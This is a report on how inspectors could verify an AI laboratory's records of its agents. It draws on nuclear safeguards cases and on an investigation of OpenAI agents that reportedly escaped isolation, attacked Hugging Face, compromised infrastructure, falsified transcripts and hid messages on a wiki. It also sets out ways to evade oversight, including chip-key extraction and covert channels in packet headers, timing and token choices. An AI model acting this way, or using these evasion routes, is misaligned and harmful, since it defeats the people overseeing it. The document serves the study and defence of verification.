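If a laboratory commits to its log entries late, it has time to falsify them first. Suppose it reports a network fault, sends nothing for three days, and then submits 6.5 million entries at once (90,000 an hour for 72 hours). The proofs would all succeed, because no entry has changed since the laboratory committed to it. The laboratory could also drop inconvenient entries from the end of the log before committing. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a biosecurity screening system for AI agents, explains that nobody can tell a shortened log from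 one that was always short unless an outsider holds the latest hash and the number of entries. The inspector can at least see that the submission is late, so a treaty could set a deadline and treat late entries as unverified.

### North Korea's plutonium declaration

Nuclear inspectors have faced the same problem with declarations that nobody altered. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material declared for peaceful use into weapons. North Korea gave the agency its first report on its nuclear material on 4 May 1992. *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994) reports that the country declared it had separated about 100 grams of plutonium from damaged fuel rods, and notes that this was too little for even a crude bomb. North Korea said it had separated the plutonium in a single campaign in 1990.

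IAEA inspectors took samples of the plutonium and of the waste from separating it. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) explains that the plutonium matched neither the waste nor the declared history of the fuel.

One clue was americium-241, which forms as the plutonium-241 in reactor plutonium slowly decays. Chemical separation removes the americium already present, so the amount that has built up since then shows roughly how long ago the separation was. Different samples gave different dates. IPPNW (2023), an international physicians' organisation that opposes nuclear weapons, recounts that the IAEA inferred at least three separations, in 1989, 1990 and 1991, and that North Korea denied this.

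If North Korea had sent the IAEA a hash of its declaration in May 1992, the hash would have matched the declaration even though samples that North Korea itself handed over contradicted it. North Korea presumably did not realise how much the samples would reveal.

The samples were much weaker evidence of the true amount. In January 1993 the IAEA told North Korea that the undeclared plutonium might be "grams or kilograms". It wanted operating records and access to two sites that it believed held nuclear waste. Inspectors had visited one of them in September and seen a single-storey building under military control, but later information indicated that the building had an underground floor. North Korea refused further access, objecting that the sites were military and that the IAEA had relied on information from a third party.

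In 1994 North Korea hurriedly unloaded the reactor's fuel in a way that prevented inspectors from reconstructing its history. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002) concludes that the agency could never verify whether the original declaration was correct and complete. A few samples were enough to show that the declaration was wrong, but the IAEA needed far more evidence to establish what was true. This asymmetry is close to the one in Zhao's proof.

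### South Africa's enrichment records

South Africa's case shows that an inspected party's own records can sometimes support its claim to have declared everything. The country secretly built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before its inspection agreement with the IAEA took effect in September 1991. The IAEA then had to judge whether South Africa had declared all of its highly enriched uranium, the material used in those weapons.

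South Africa had to keep records for only five years, but many of its records went back to the mid-1970s. The inspectors asked for the accounts and operating records of its enrichment plants, including electricity use since 1980. *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (IAEA, 1992) describes how they compared these records with one another and analysed many uranium samples. A speaker in an oral history published by PNNL, a US government laboratory, says the IAEA could assess completeness only because fifteen years of records had survived.

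The physics of enrichment also helped, because a plant splits uranium into one stream with more uranium-235 and another with less, without creating or destroying any. The uranium-235 going in should therefore equal the total coming out in the two streams, plus losses. Anyone who had secretly removed highly enriched uranium would have had to falsify this balance as well.

In 1992, the balance for the pilot plant, which made the weapons material, did not add up. The discrepancy did not prove concealment, because the plant had measured its depleted uranium, a large part of the balance, without proper controls. The inspectors greatly reduced the discrepancy after examining many thousands of records, as well as technical reports on chemical losses. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) found it "reasonable to conclude" that the amount the plant could have produced was consistent with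 the amount declared. This is a judgement about plausibility and does not meet Zhao's standard for "supported".

The same investigation shows that a good material account can leave out what the material was for. In 1992 the inspectors visited Vastrap, a military site in the Kalahari Desert, where their hosts told them that a metal building was an air force store and workshop. They found no evidence of nuclear testing, and the 1992 report doesn't mention any shafts. In March 1993 South Africa's president revealed the former weapons programme, and the IAEA's next report identified Vastrap as the site of two shafts dug for nuclear tests and abandoned in 1977. The uranium declaration appears to have been complete, yet for more than a year the inspectors who checked it had no official account of the uranium's purpose. A laboratory could likewise account for every chip-hour and still conceal the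 purpose of the work.

South Africa also withheld shipping documents to protect its foreign suppliers, had no records of the natural and depleted uranium supplied to the weapons programme, and destroyed most of the programme's classified documents just before the president's announcement.

The IAEA's success depended on open access and on nuclear material, whose quantities have to balance. Agent work has no equivalent of uranium-235 or americium. A chip normally keeps no trace of earlier work once it moves on to another job, so an inspector who arrives late has less to examine. The nearest equivalent to a material balance is the chips' total capacity, which limits how much work could have been done but doesn't show what the work was.

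### What early commitment still adds

The plant's operating records were useful partly because the people who wrote them in the late 1970s could hardly have known which figures the IAEA would compare in 1992. But the IAEA had no hashes from that time, so it had to judge for itself whether anybody had rewritten the records since. A commitment to the records made while the plant was running would have settled that question.

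The same reasoning is the best argument that committed logs are useful even though they may be false. A laboratory that commits its log every hour makes 744 statements in March, and it has to choose any lies in them before it knows what the inspector will ask or what evidence will turn up.

Suppose a defector tells the inspector in June that 4,500 agents worked on AI research in a second building on 12 March. Without commitments, the laboratory could then write 4,500 entries for that day, label them office work, and claim that the defector misunderstood. Commitments prevent it from inserting those entries later, so it has to either admit that its log was incomplete or deny that the agents existed, which an electricity bill or a second witness might disprove. If it logged the agents in March under a false label, it cannot change that label now, even if the defector brought out evidence that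 contradicts it.

Early commitment also protects an honest laboratory. If the 4,500 agents were doing office work, the laboratory can open entries that it committed to three months before the accusation, so the accuser cannot claim that the laboratory invented them in response.

A false log is harder to maintain the more it has to agree with other evidence. Omissions are the easiest lies to maintain, since a separate secret project may never appear in the main laboratory's records. The inspector's questions may also be predictable. If the treaty caps the number of research agents, the laboratory knows from the first day which number to falsify. Software could divide every research count, token total and chip-hour figure by ten, and the entries would still agree with one another. Only evidence the laboratory had not written, such as electricity meter readings or chip delivery records, would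 contradict them.

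## A test case: outside investigators and OpenAI's agent records

In the summer of 2026, three outside researchers investigating a break-in at Hugging Face spent six days reading OpenAI's internal records of its agents' actions, then published an estimate of how much was missing from the records. During a cybersecurity test in July, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face.

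The results appeared on 26 August in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of the three researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, work at METR. The third, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, worked under contract to METR. They wanted to understand the agents' behaviour, whereas a treaty inspector might only want to count agents. But they faced the inspector's main problem, which is how to tell whether a laboratory has handed over everything relevant.

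### The terms of access

METR and OpenAI agreed on the terms on 29 July. The investigators could answer seven questions about the agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July, dates that OpenAI chose, and nearly all the records they saw came from 7 July or later. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and they continued to compromise OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July, but both were out of scope. The quality of OpenAI's safeguards and of its own investigation was also out of scope.

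The investigators could study the agents' logs only in OpenAI's offices, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. OpenAI first offered them two days there, then invited them back twice for two days each time. They had no direct access to data on OpenAI's infrastructure, so they had to request each dataset from the company and wait for it. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not run the unreleased model behind about 95% of the attacking agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either.

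METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free credits to run OpenAI's models. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report. For example, it allowed only thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, while METR's private version had more than a hundred. The two sides tried to agree on how to describe each redaction. The report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

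### What the investigators received

OpenAI supplied two main kinds of record. One was a 20 July copy of the agents' main message board. It had 1.2 million entries, mostly file fragments, which the investigators pieced together into more than 70,000 messages and files. The other was a set of transcripts, each recording one agent's written reasoning and actions. Most of these were very long, and a transcript is far more detailed than an entry in an internal deployment log.

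OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts, about 80 at the start and about 200 more on request, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On 3 August METR proposed a much broader set, but offered to continue without it if the report could describe the gap. OpenAI accepted the offer, saying the broader set would take substantial extra time to assemble. After a test showed how much was missing, OpenAI changed its mind and provided 1,196 transcripts on the third visit. Some of these were also in the first set, so the investigators had about 1,300 in total.

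The second set was better partly because of how OpenAI chose it. A search for signs of an intrusion finds what the company already knows to look for. The later search simply included every transcript from the test that mentioned the message board between 7 and 13 July. Outsiders can understand that rule and think about what it would miss, although they still relied on OpenAI to apply it.

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the missing times with the time and computing power available. The investigators therefore looked for moments when an agent had seen the real time, for example by running a command that displays the date, and estimated the times of the actions in between. They checked the method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 actions. Start and end times would be enough to count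 the agents running in a given hour, but not to establish which of two agents acted first.

### How they measured coverage

If an agent posted a message, the board should show the message and the agent's transcript should show the action that posted it. The investigators could therefore check the transcripts for completeness by picking messages from the board and looking for them in the transcripts. Zhao's auditor tests completeness in the same way.

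On the second visit, the investigators drew 100 messages at random, excluding files, and had AI systems search the first 285 transcripts for the messages' authors. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the search found authors for only three of those. OpenAI then repeated the test with 2,000 messages. About 300 were clearly about the attack, and OpenAI traced 25% of them. Allowing for authors the search missed, the first 285 transcripts probably covered about 30% of the relevant activity.

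On the third visit, they repeated the test with all 1,300 transcripts and a new sample of 100 messages from 7 to 13 July:

| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the author's transcript and the action that posted the message | 93 |
| Found the author's transcript but not the action | 6 |
| Found no author | 1 |

METR concludes that the agents in its dataset were responsible for "well over 95%" of the activity on the board, since 99 of the 100 messages came from agents whose transcripts it had. It also concludes that the transcripts captured only "a bit over 90%" of the activity, because the search found the action itself for only 93 messages. Most transcripts had small gaps. Some ended early, and others had lost a stretch of work when the system reset the agent's container, the sealed-off environment in which it ran. One agent later found messages of its own that it did not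 remember sending.

A separate estimate, based on how often resets happened and how long they lasted, suggested that resets had erased 3–4% of the agents' activity, which fits the search result. But the sample was only 100 messages, so at the usual 95% confidence level, the share of activity captured could be between about 86% and 97%, and the share of activity by agents in the dataset could be as low as 94.5%. A sample of 1,000 with the same success rate would narrow the first range to about 91–95%.

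Both percentages describe activity on one message board. An agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board could be missing from both records, and the test would not reveal it. OpenAI estimated that this board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages that agents exchanged through the same internal system. METR thought this plausible but did not check it carefully. Agents also shared files through outside services, though METR's scans suggested this was a small part of their communication.

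### What they could not rule out

Agents might have edited or deleted messages before OpenAI copied the board. By 19 July, the day before the copy, they had administrator rights on computers that ran the system hosting it. METR found failed attempts to change messages but no successful ones, and thought significant tampering was unlikely. Agents had also falsified small parts of some transcripts, which METR estimated at more than 7% of the total. METR found no case of an agent altering a transcript afterwards, but could not exclude the possibility. OpenAI said it had not redacted the transcripts, and METR noticed no sign of redaction but had no other evidence for the claim.

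The investigators also had to trust the AI systems that did most of the reading. In *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, Albergotti (2026) compares the length of the transcripts to that of 10,000 typical novels. To read them all in six days, each of the three investigators would have had to read the equivalent of more than 500 novels a day. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol instead, often as large groups of agents that divided up the work. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators could check only part of it.

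Sol was an awkward choice because about 5% of the attacking agents ran on the same model. It tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case it did not make clear that an agent's use of stolen credentials was malicious. A second Sol analyst suggested that the first had been too harsh, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the action. Wijk told The Indian Express that the analysis was "very credulous". In simpler mistakes, one analyst left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

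METR could not rule out that Sol had lied in its analysis. METR thinks a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but the team could not have done the work in six days without AI. Any inspector examining the work of thousands of agents will face the same choice between slower human analysis and faster but more error-prone AI analysis. The speed of the analysis also depended on OpenAI, which raised the team's limit from 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit to 400 million on the last.

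### Were the terms good enough?

Critics mostly praised the investigators but objected to the conditions they worked under. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, credit OpenAI for inviting outsiders at all, but object that a company with a financial interest in the findings decided who would investigate and what they would see. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, told The Indian Express that the investigation had covered "a small part" of what happened. He thinks the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure probably matters more for judging how serious the incident was. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, pointed out that outsiders get access to nuclear and aviation companies' systems even though those companies also care about intellectual property.

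METR acknowledges that its work depends on good relations with AI companies, and that it worried a harsh report might discourage them from inviting investigators again. It says these concerns influenced its decisions about drafting and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions. A treaty inspector should not have to worry that an unwelcome finding will end the inspections.

METR defends the exercise as "an excellent precedent" for independent investigations. OpenAI let outsiders in while its own inquiry was still under way, and gave them more than a thousand transcripts that it said were unredacted. The company also benefited, and acknowledges in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that the assessment informed its own analysis. But METR's staff do not think voluntary access is enough. Jackson and Ford report Cotra's view that the public shouldn't have to rely on companies choosing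 to bring in investigators or share data. METR's president, Chris Painter, later told a US Senate subcommittee that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have actually done (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

The precedent is valuable because it shows that a laboratory can open detailed agent records to outsiders within weeks, but it did not oblige OpenAI to open other records. In May, a different group of its agents had used a German programming wiki as a message board. The Next Web, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI's officials knew about this for weeks without making it public. Two outside researchers discovered it in late August by searching the open web, where the agents had left more than 15,000 edits. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, writes that the company confirmed the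 incident only after Reuters reported it.

METR had asked for more in July, before its investigation began. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wanted independent researchers to lead investigations of the most serious incidents, or at least review them in depth. It wanted them to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. A full investigation might take weeks or months. At OpenAI, METR got the interviews and, eventually, a nearly complete set of transcripts for one week. It could not run the main model, and its investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. An inspector checking a cap on research agents could manage without the training data, but would need the right to search the records directly.

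### What commitments would have changed

Suppose OpenAI had cryptographically committed to every transcript as its agents worked, and an outside party had received a signed root each hour. METR could then have tested two things it had to leave open: whether an agent had later changed an entry, and whether OpenAI had rewritten the transcripts before handing them over. A passage OpenAI withheld would have shown up as a missing entry.

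Commitments would also have let the investigators draw transcripts at random from a numbered list instead of relying on OpenAI's searches. If the company had run 50,000 agents in all (an invented figure), the 1,200 on the message board would have been 2.4% of them, and a random draw of 200 transcripts would have had a 99% chance of including at least one from this group. The hourly roots would also have shown the latest time each action could have happened, although a log that recorded the time of each action would have been more useful.

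The message board is harder to protect in this way. OpenAI never intended it as a record, so it would have had little reason to commit to the board's contents. Commitments could not have recovered work lost in resets if the software had never saved it, or exposed a passage that an agent had falsified before the hourly root. Messages exchanged through outside services would still have been missing. Cryptography also would not have widened the investigation's scope, added investigators or made Sol less likely to accept claims uncritically.

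### If the host had been hostile

OpenAI supplied both the message board and the transcripts used in the coverage test. The test worked because the company was apparently not trying to defeat it. A hostile laboratory could have removed 200 agents' transcripts and deleted the same agents' messages from the board. The investigators would then have drawn their sample from the remaining messages and traced about as many to transcripts as before.

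This deception would have carried some risk. Other agents had read and answered the missing messages, so their transcripts might have mentioned agents that appeared nowhere else, and the laboratory would have had to find and alter those passages too. Commitments made during the test would have prevented such alterations, unless the laboratory had falsified the records from the beginning. But the laboratory could have avoided most of this difficulty by withholding the records of a group of agents that had no contact with the rest, such as those in a separate research project.

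A hostile laboratory could also have used the terms of access against the investigators. OpenAI repeated the test that showed its first set of data was inadequate, reported a result of roughly 30%, and supplied more data. Another laboratory could have disputed the method and ended the visit after two days. It could also have supplied an analyst model trained to overlook certain kinds of work, so an inspector would need to bring a model from elsewhere and run it on computers the laboratory did not control. The laboratory would probably resist this because its secrets would leave the building.

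The investigators did have one useful piece of evidence that OpenAI had not written. Hugging Face reported that it had cut off the agents' access on 13 July, and the transcripts were consistent with this. That evidence existed because the agents had attacked another company, which kept its own records. No outside company has a reason to record what agents do when they spend a month on research inside their laboratory's own datacentre.

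## Recording activity outside the inspected party's control

An inspector who wants an independent record of a laboratory's work has to arrange for one. Engineers have two main ideas for keeping a record on site that the laboratory cannot alter or forge. The chips could sign a record of what they run, using a key that their owner cannot read, or a device on the cables could record the data entering and leaving the machines.

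### Logs that chips sign

A signed log depends on secure boot, a check that a chip makes whenever it starts. The chip runs system software, the low-level programs that control everything else on it, only if an approved party has signed that software. This is normally the chip's manufacturer, but Baker and colleagues think it may be feasible to give the role to an inspector by cancelling the old approval keys.

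Some chips also offer confidential computing, which runs a program in a sealed area that the rest of the machine, including its administrator, should not be able to read or change. An outsider can use attestation to check what is running there. *πCreds* (2026), a paper on private digital credentials, explains that the manufacturer puts a signing key in the device, which uses it to sign each output together with a measurement (in effect a hash) of the loaded code.

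An internal deployment log could use the same features. The laboratory and the inspector would agree on a logging program and include it in the approved system software. When staff loaded a model, the program would hash its weights. While agents used the model, the program would count tokens and chip-hours and sign an entry for each session. The inspector would check the signatures and confirm that the measurement matched the agreed program. An engineer could no longer avoid the log by running a copy of the model from a private script, because the script would run under the same system software.

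Baker and colleagues call such signed entries workload certificates. They think secure boot might also stop a laboratory from deleting certificates or failing to create them, which would help make the record complete as well as accurate. A limited version of the certificates already exists as open-source software, but the comprehensive version is only an outline. One unsolved problem is how the software would identify a model whose weights the laboratory had disguised. The chip also cannot determine what the work is for, so disputes over what counts as research would remain.

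Speed is probably not the main obstacle to using confidential computing. *πCreds* reports that it slows many language-model workloads very little, although *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that the extra encryption may cause unacceptable delays in some cases. The UK's AI Security Institute has already used the technology to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that a version fit for verification is one to four years away. Nvidia's H100 already supports confidential computing on a single chip, but it is unclear how well current versions would withstand a determined adversary.

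To believe a signed log, the inspector has to trust the company that designed the chip, the factory that made it, whoever approves its system software and whoever wrote the logging program. A Chinese inspector at an American laboratory would probably rely on an American chip designer, which the US government could pressure in secret. An American inspector would have the same difficulty with Chinese chips.

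### When the owner holds the hardware

The inspector also has to trust that the laboratory has not tampered with the chips. In 2025, researchers published two practical attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that use physical access to a machine to extract secrets from the sealed areas of current server processors. *TEE Anchor* (2026), which proposes a defence, traces both attacks to the predictable way these processors encrypt their memory.

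Such an attack can expose the attestation key, and *πCreds* concludes that this removes the guarantee completely. A laboratory that had the key could write a false log on an ordinary computer and sign it as if the chip had produced it, and the inspector would find every signature valid.

Manufacturers exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to resist. That is reasonable for a typical customer, who rents computing from a cloud company and worries mainly about hackers or a curious administrator. In an arms-control inspection, however, the inspected party owns the machines, may keep them for years, and may have help from an intelligence service. Physical access isn't always necessary. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on that technology, cites a 2026 paper that describes extracting a root secret from an AMD server processor with software alone.

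The memory flaw is in the hardware, so an update won't remove it. As of 2026, *TEE Anchor* considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust fix. One consumer version of Intel's technology resisted this type of attack, but Intel discontinued it, partly because it was slow. Replacing chips would also be expensive. Baker and colleagues calculate that four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

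They expect other flaws too, because chip designers usually have to choose between speed and security, and customers pay for speed. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in confidential computing and related security technologies made by Intel and its rival AMD. The count partly reflects how hard people were looking for flaws, but it would not reassure a government whose rival had strong reasons to look harder.

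Both 2025 attacks involve attaching a device to the machine, so guards and cameras would make them much harder, but the inspector would then be relying on the guards as well as the chip. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) argues that treaty hardware should aim to make tampering evident and need not make it impossible. That is easier to achieve, but Ansari also surveys 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that those a treaty would need most are the least developed.

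One option is a meter inside the chip that counts arithmetic operations. The H100 already has counters, but they exist for debugging, and software can access them. Ansari cites an estimate that a proper meter would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

Signed logs would be more useful against someone without the laboratory's control over its hardware. An AI agent hiding its actions from the company cannot open a server and attach a probe, and most employees could not do so unnoticed. If the laboratory itself is hostile, Baker and colleagues prefer to separate the machines that do the work from the machines that check it.

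### Recording traffic on the cables

A network tap copies the data crossing a cable without interrupting it. On optical fibre, the simplest kind is a splitter that diverts part of the light into a second fibre. Using taps does not require new AI chips, and financial regulation has already created a market for them. The German stock exchange uses 60 devices to copy and timestamp the traffic on its trading network.

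The cost depends mostly on where the taps go. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya, 2026) estimates that taps on the links between a datacentre and the outside world would cost less than 0.01% of the datacentre's price, and taps between the machines inside about 0.2–1.5%. The internal taps would probably have to record random samples, because chips exchange far more data with one another than with the outside. Many short links also use copper, on which a splitter does not work. Copper taps would be expensive and complex, and manufacturing could not begin for at least a year.

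For internal deployment, a tap at the edge of the datacentre is cheap but misses a lot. Suppose a researcher in the office asks an agent to improve a training program, and the agent and its model both run in the datacentre. The tap would record the instruction and the final report, but it might record nothing of the hundred steps in between or of the fifty helper agents involved.

A tap around a smaller group of servers would record more. If the model ran on one group and the agent's software on another, every request to the model and every reply would cross a tap.

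### One request, from the cable to the isolated room

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) describes how taps could form part of a complete inspection system. It is a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published so that experts can find its mistakes. It assumes the hard case, in which every other company in the country helps the laboratory deceive the inspector. It also assumes that the inspector wants to steal the laboratory's secrets.

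Suppose an agent asks a model to fix a fault in a training program. The model runs on a monitored group of servers, and the agent's software runs outside it. The record of the request begins as follows:

1. The request enters the group over a tapped cable, and the model's reply leaves over the same cable. The tap sees a continuous stream of data that also contains file transfers, administrators' commands and other users' requests. It does not try to identify the agent's request.
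2. The tap hashes the data in small batches. It adds no timestamps, because the last digits of a precise time could carry a hidden message. The laboratory and the inspector each note when a hash arrives.
3. The hashes travel along a fibre that splits in two, so both sides receive and store the same ones.
4. The laboratory has its own copy of the traffic, from which it recomputes the hashes. This confirms that the tap has sent the inspector nothing else.
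5. The laboratory keeps the original data, or enough information to reproduce it exactly, and writes a manifest. This is a list of claims about what the data were, for example that a certain range of hashes covers the model's reply to a certain request.

The laboratory writes the manifest, as it does an internal deployment log, and may lie in it. But every claim has to account for particular data that the tap has already recorded, so if the laboratory leaves out the agent's request, a range of hashes will have no explanation. The manifest can have a private version with full details and a public one with only broad labels, such as "model reply" or "file download", so that the inspector can choose which kinds of data to examine.

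Weeks later, the inspector challenges a random interval of hashes that happens to include the request. The check takes place in an isolated room inside the laboratory's datacentre, on computers with no outside connection except a few controlled links:

1. The inspector sends the challenge through a cable that carries data in only one direction.
2. The laboratory supplies the original data for that interval, the matching manifest entries, and technical details of how the model ran.
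3. The room contains at least three small groups of computers, one trusted by the laboratory, one by the inspector and one by a third party. Each group hashes the data, compares the result with the tap's hashes, reassembles the request and the reply, and checks them against the manifest.
4. Each group re-executes the computation to see whether the declared model gives the recorded reply.
5. Software then reads the exchange to judge whether it was permitted, for example whether the model was on an approved list.
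6. If all the groups agree, a short result goes to both sides.

The tap would prevent the substitution of harmless text that Brömme describes, because it hashes what crosses the cable. If the manifest labeled a session as customer support but the session contained a request to fix a training program, the screening software would find that request.

The inspector doesn't have to check much of the traffic. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,000 random checks have a 95% chance of including at least one false record, however large the datacentre is. The inspector also has to recognise that the record is false, which is harder when it misstates the purpose of a session than when it misstates the identity of a model.

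The inspector can also challenge old records again with better software. A laboratory that disguised its research in March would have to fool the following year's screening programs as well as the ones it had already tested. For the full benefit, a treaty should require the laboratory to commit to the manifest every hour, as it would to an ordinary log.

Three outcomes end a check before it reaches a normal result:

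- The original data are missing or do not match the hash. The laboratory has then failed the challenge.
- Re-execution does not give the recorded reply. The laboratory may have supplied false details or run something other than what it claimed, but a technical fault could have the same effect, so the two sides investigate.
- The groups of computers disagree. No result leaves the room, and the disagreement itself leads to an investigation.

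Under Cankaya's rule on missing data, a laboratory cannot benefit from losing data that the tap has hashed. In Zhao's examples, by contrast, lost approval records led to a verdict of "undecidable".

### Why each side brings its own devices

A single chip that both governments trusted would make this system much simpler. Cankaya advises researchers to give developing one a very low priority, because nobody has an accepted way to prove that a chip contains no hidden function. Researchers have shown that a factory could plant one by altering the trace impurities that control how a circuit behaves. This leaves the circuit's layout unchanged, and even an electron microscope is unlikely to reveal it. Nuclear arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple circuits.

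Under this design, both sides therefore need to trust only parts they can easily inspect. An optical splitter can be as simple as two glass fibres fused together, which an inspector can examine under a microscope. Each side supplies its own digital devices and uses them to check the other's.

The inspector's tap sends the hashes over a cable, where a splitter copies everything the tap sends to let the laboratory check that no secrets go out with them. The tap could still hide a message in tiny variations of timing or light, so the laboratory's equipment receives the hashes and sends them again on its own schedule. Because the laboratory could alter the hashes at this step, another splitter returns the new signal to the tap, which compares it with the original.

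The same reasoning explains why the isolated room has three groups of computers. A flaw in one supplier's chips could corrupt one group's verdict, but the other two groups' verdicts would then differ from it. This protection is weaker the more the groups have in common, because a flaw in a shared processor design or in copied code could affect all three.

Duplication also lets any party block a result by making its own computers disagree. Cankaya would limit how many faults each side may have before it comes under suspicion.

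### A gateway for a whole datacentre

In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) specify in more detail a recording device for the edge of a datacentre, which they call the Secure Gateway Device. It hashes the traffic and rewrites parts of it to remove hidden messages.

Data travel in packets, and each packet has a header with fields that the sender can partly choose, such as a port number. A sender who picks port 5000 for "no" and 5001 for "yes" conveys one bit per connection, or about 10 megabytes a day at 1,000 connections a second. To prevent this, the gateway replaces such fields with random numbers. Each side commits to its own number before either reveals one, and the gateway combines the two so that neither side controls the result. The gateway also releases packets on a fixed schedule, so that their timing carries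 as little information as possible.

Cankaya and colleagues have simulated the gateway in the programming language Python but have not built it. The simulation processed about 39 megabits per second. A typical link at the edge of a datacentre carries 100 gigabits per second, about 2,500 times as much.

Their case for higher speeds relies on equipment built by others, including a modified network switch on which another research team has rewritten headers at 100 gigabits per second. They also extrapolate from a published hashing circuit that twelve copies would handle about 410 gigabits per second and take up 13% of a programmable chip that costs around $4,000. They estimate that a datacentre with 100,000 AI chips would send out roughly 320 gigabits per second, so hashing all of it looks feasible. Nobody has yet shown that the parts work together at that speed.

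Storage looks affordable too. On deliberately pessimistic assumptions, the same datacentre would have to keep 1,260 petabytes of original data a year. That would fill 45,000 hard drives costing about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the datacentre's cost. The estimate covers customers' chat traffic but leaves out prompts, which are small by comparison. Agents may send much more prompt data, because their software can resend the whole record of a session at every step. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

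An inspector could guess the contents of a hashed packet if there were few possibilities, a problem that salts solve in an ordinary log. If each packet carried a single token in a predictable format, the inspector could hash all 200,000 or so tokens in the model's vocabulary and find the one that matched. The proposed remedy is to send at least ten tokens at a time, or to hash a hundred packets together, so that there are too many possibilities to try.

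The largest remaining gap is that a laboratory could hide information in the model's replies. Slight variations in how chips round numbers can change which token a model produces, so a laboratory could choose among the possible tokens to encode a message in text that looks ordinary. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that replies could carry about 0.1 hidden bits per token, even if inspectors re-run them. With 200,000 chips each producing 2,000 tokens a second, that is 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This is a worst case, in which the laboratory controls every reply and the chips are always busy. More exact re-execution could greatly reduce the capacity.

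Research results can be much smaller than stolen models. A 2,000-word description of a better training method takes up about 12 kilobytes and would leave the building in a few thousandths of a second at 40 megabits per second. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a laboratory could also send about one kilobit a day by faking hardware failures at chosen moments. At that rate, the description would take about three months to send.

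The gateway makes it harder to get the results of hidden work out of the datacentre, but it does not prevent the work itself or tightly limit hidden instructions coming in. During internal deployment, secret research agents could therefore work behind the gateway for weeks. To detect them, an inspector would need taps on the internal network or a way to account for how busy the chips were. The gateway also leaves several other problems to other systems, including judging whether declared work is allowed and finding undeclared datacentres.

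### What exists and what is still a proposal

Most of the individual parts exist, but nobody has published a test of the whole system against a capable opponent.

| Part | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing | Commercial AI chips and server processors | Resistance to an owner who can open the machine |
| Signed workload certificates | A limited open-source version | A version that records everything a chip runs |
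| Operation meter in the chip | Counters intended for debugging | A working tamper-evident prototype |
| Taps on optical fibre | Commercial devices, in use at stock exchanges | Proof that splitters work on the fastest links between AI chips |
| Removal of hidden messages from headers | A modified switch that works at 100 gigabits per second | A version with fixed circuits that neither side can reprogram |
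| Secure Gateway Device | A specification and a slow simulation | A physical device |
| Isolated room with three groups of computers | Simpler arms-control devices that give a yes-or-no result | A version that can check AI workloads |

*AI Verification is needed for the US & China* (2026), a post by Amodo, describes a pilot of a first system combining network taps with re-execution, on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Amodo is a hardware engineering firm that builds such equipment, so it has a commercial interest in the idea. The post also describes a test site at the start-up Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification devices on racks of H100s. The team controls the test plan and publishes its failures as well as its successes, so its findings should be more informative than a demonstration by the designers. The post reports no results from either project.

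A successful pilot on one rack would show that the parts can work together, but it would provide little evidence about security in a datacentre with 100,000 chips, hundreds of staff and a government that wants the inspection to fail.

### Guarded buildings, known cables and undeclared sites

The tap records only what crosses the cable it is on, so the inspector has to know about every cable. If the laboratory ran one extra fibre out of the building, its agents could use it, and the tapped cables would show nothing unusual. Radio signals, sound and the power supply can also carry data. Cankaya thinks filters, shielding and deliberate noise can realistically hold these hidden channels below a few kilobits per second, but not eliminate them.

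The working paper therefore assumes heavy physical security. Guards or sensors would continuously watch the outside of the building, the tap cables, everyone who goes in, and which machines they touch. Inspectors would examine random samples of the splitters, seals and sensors, and send some parts to a laboratory if necessary. A researcher who read the agents' results on a screen inside the building could remember them, so the guards would have to limit who works there as well as what they carry.

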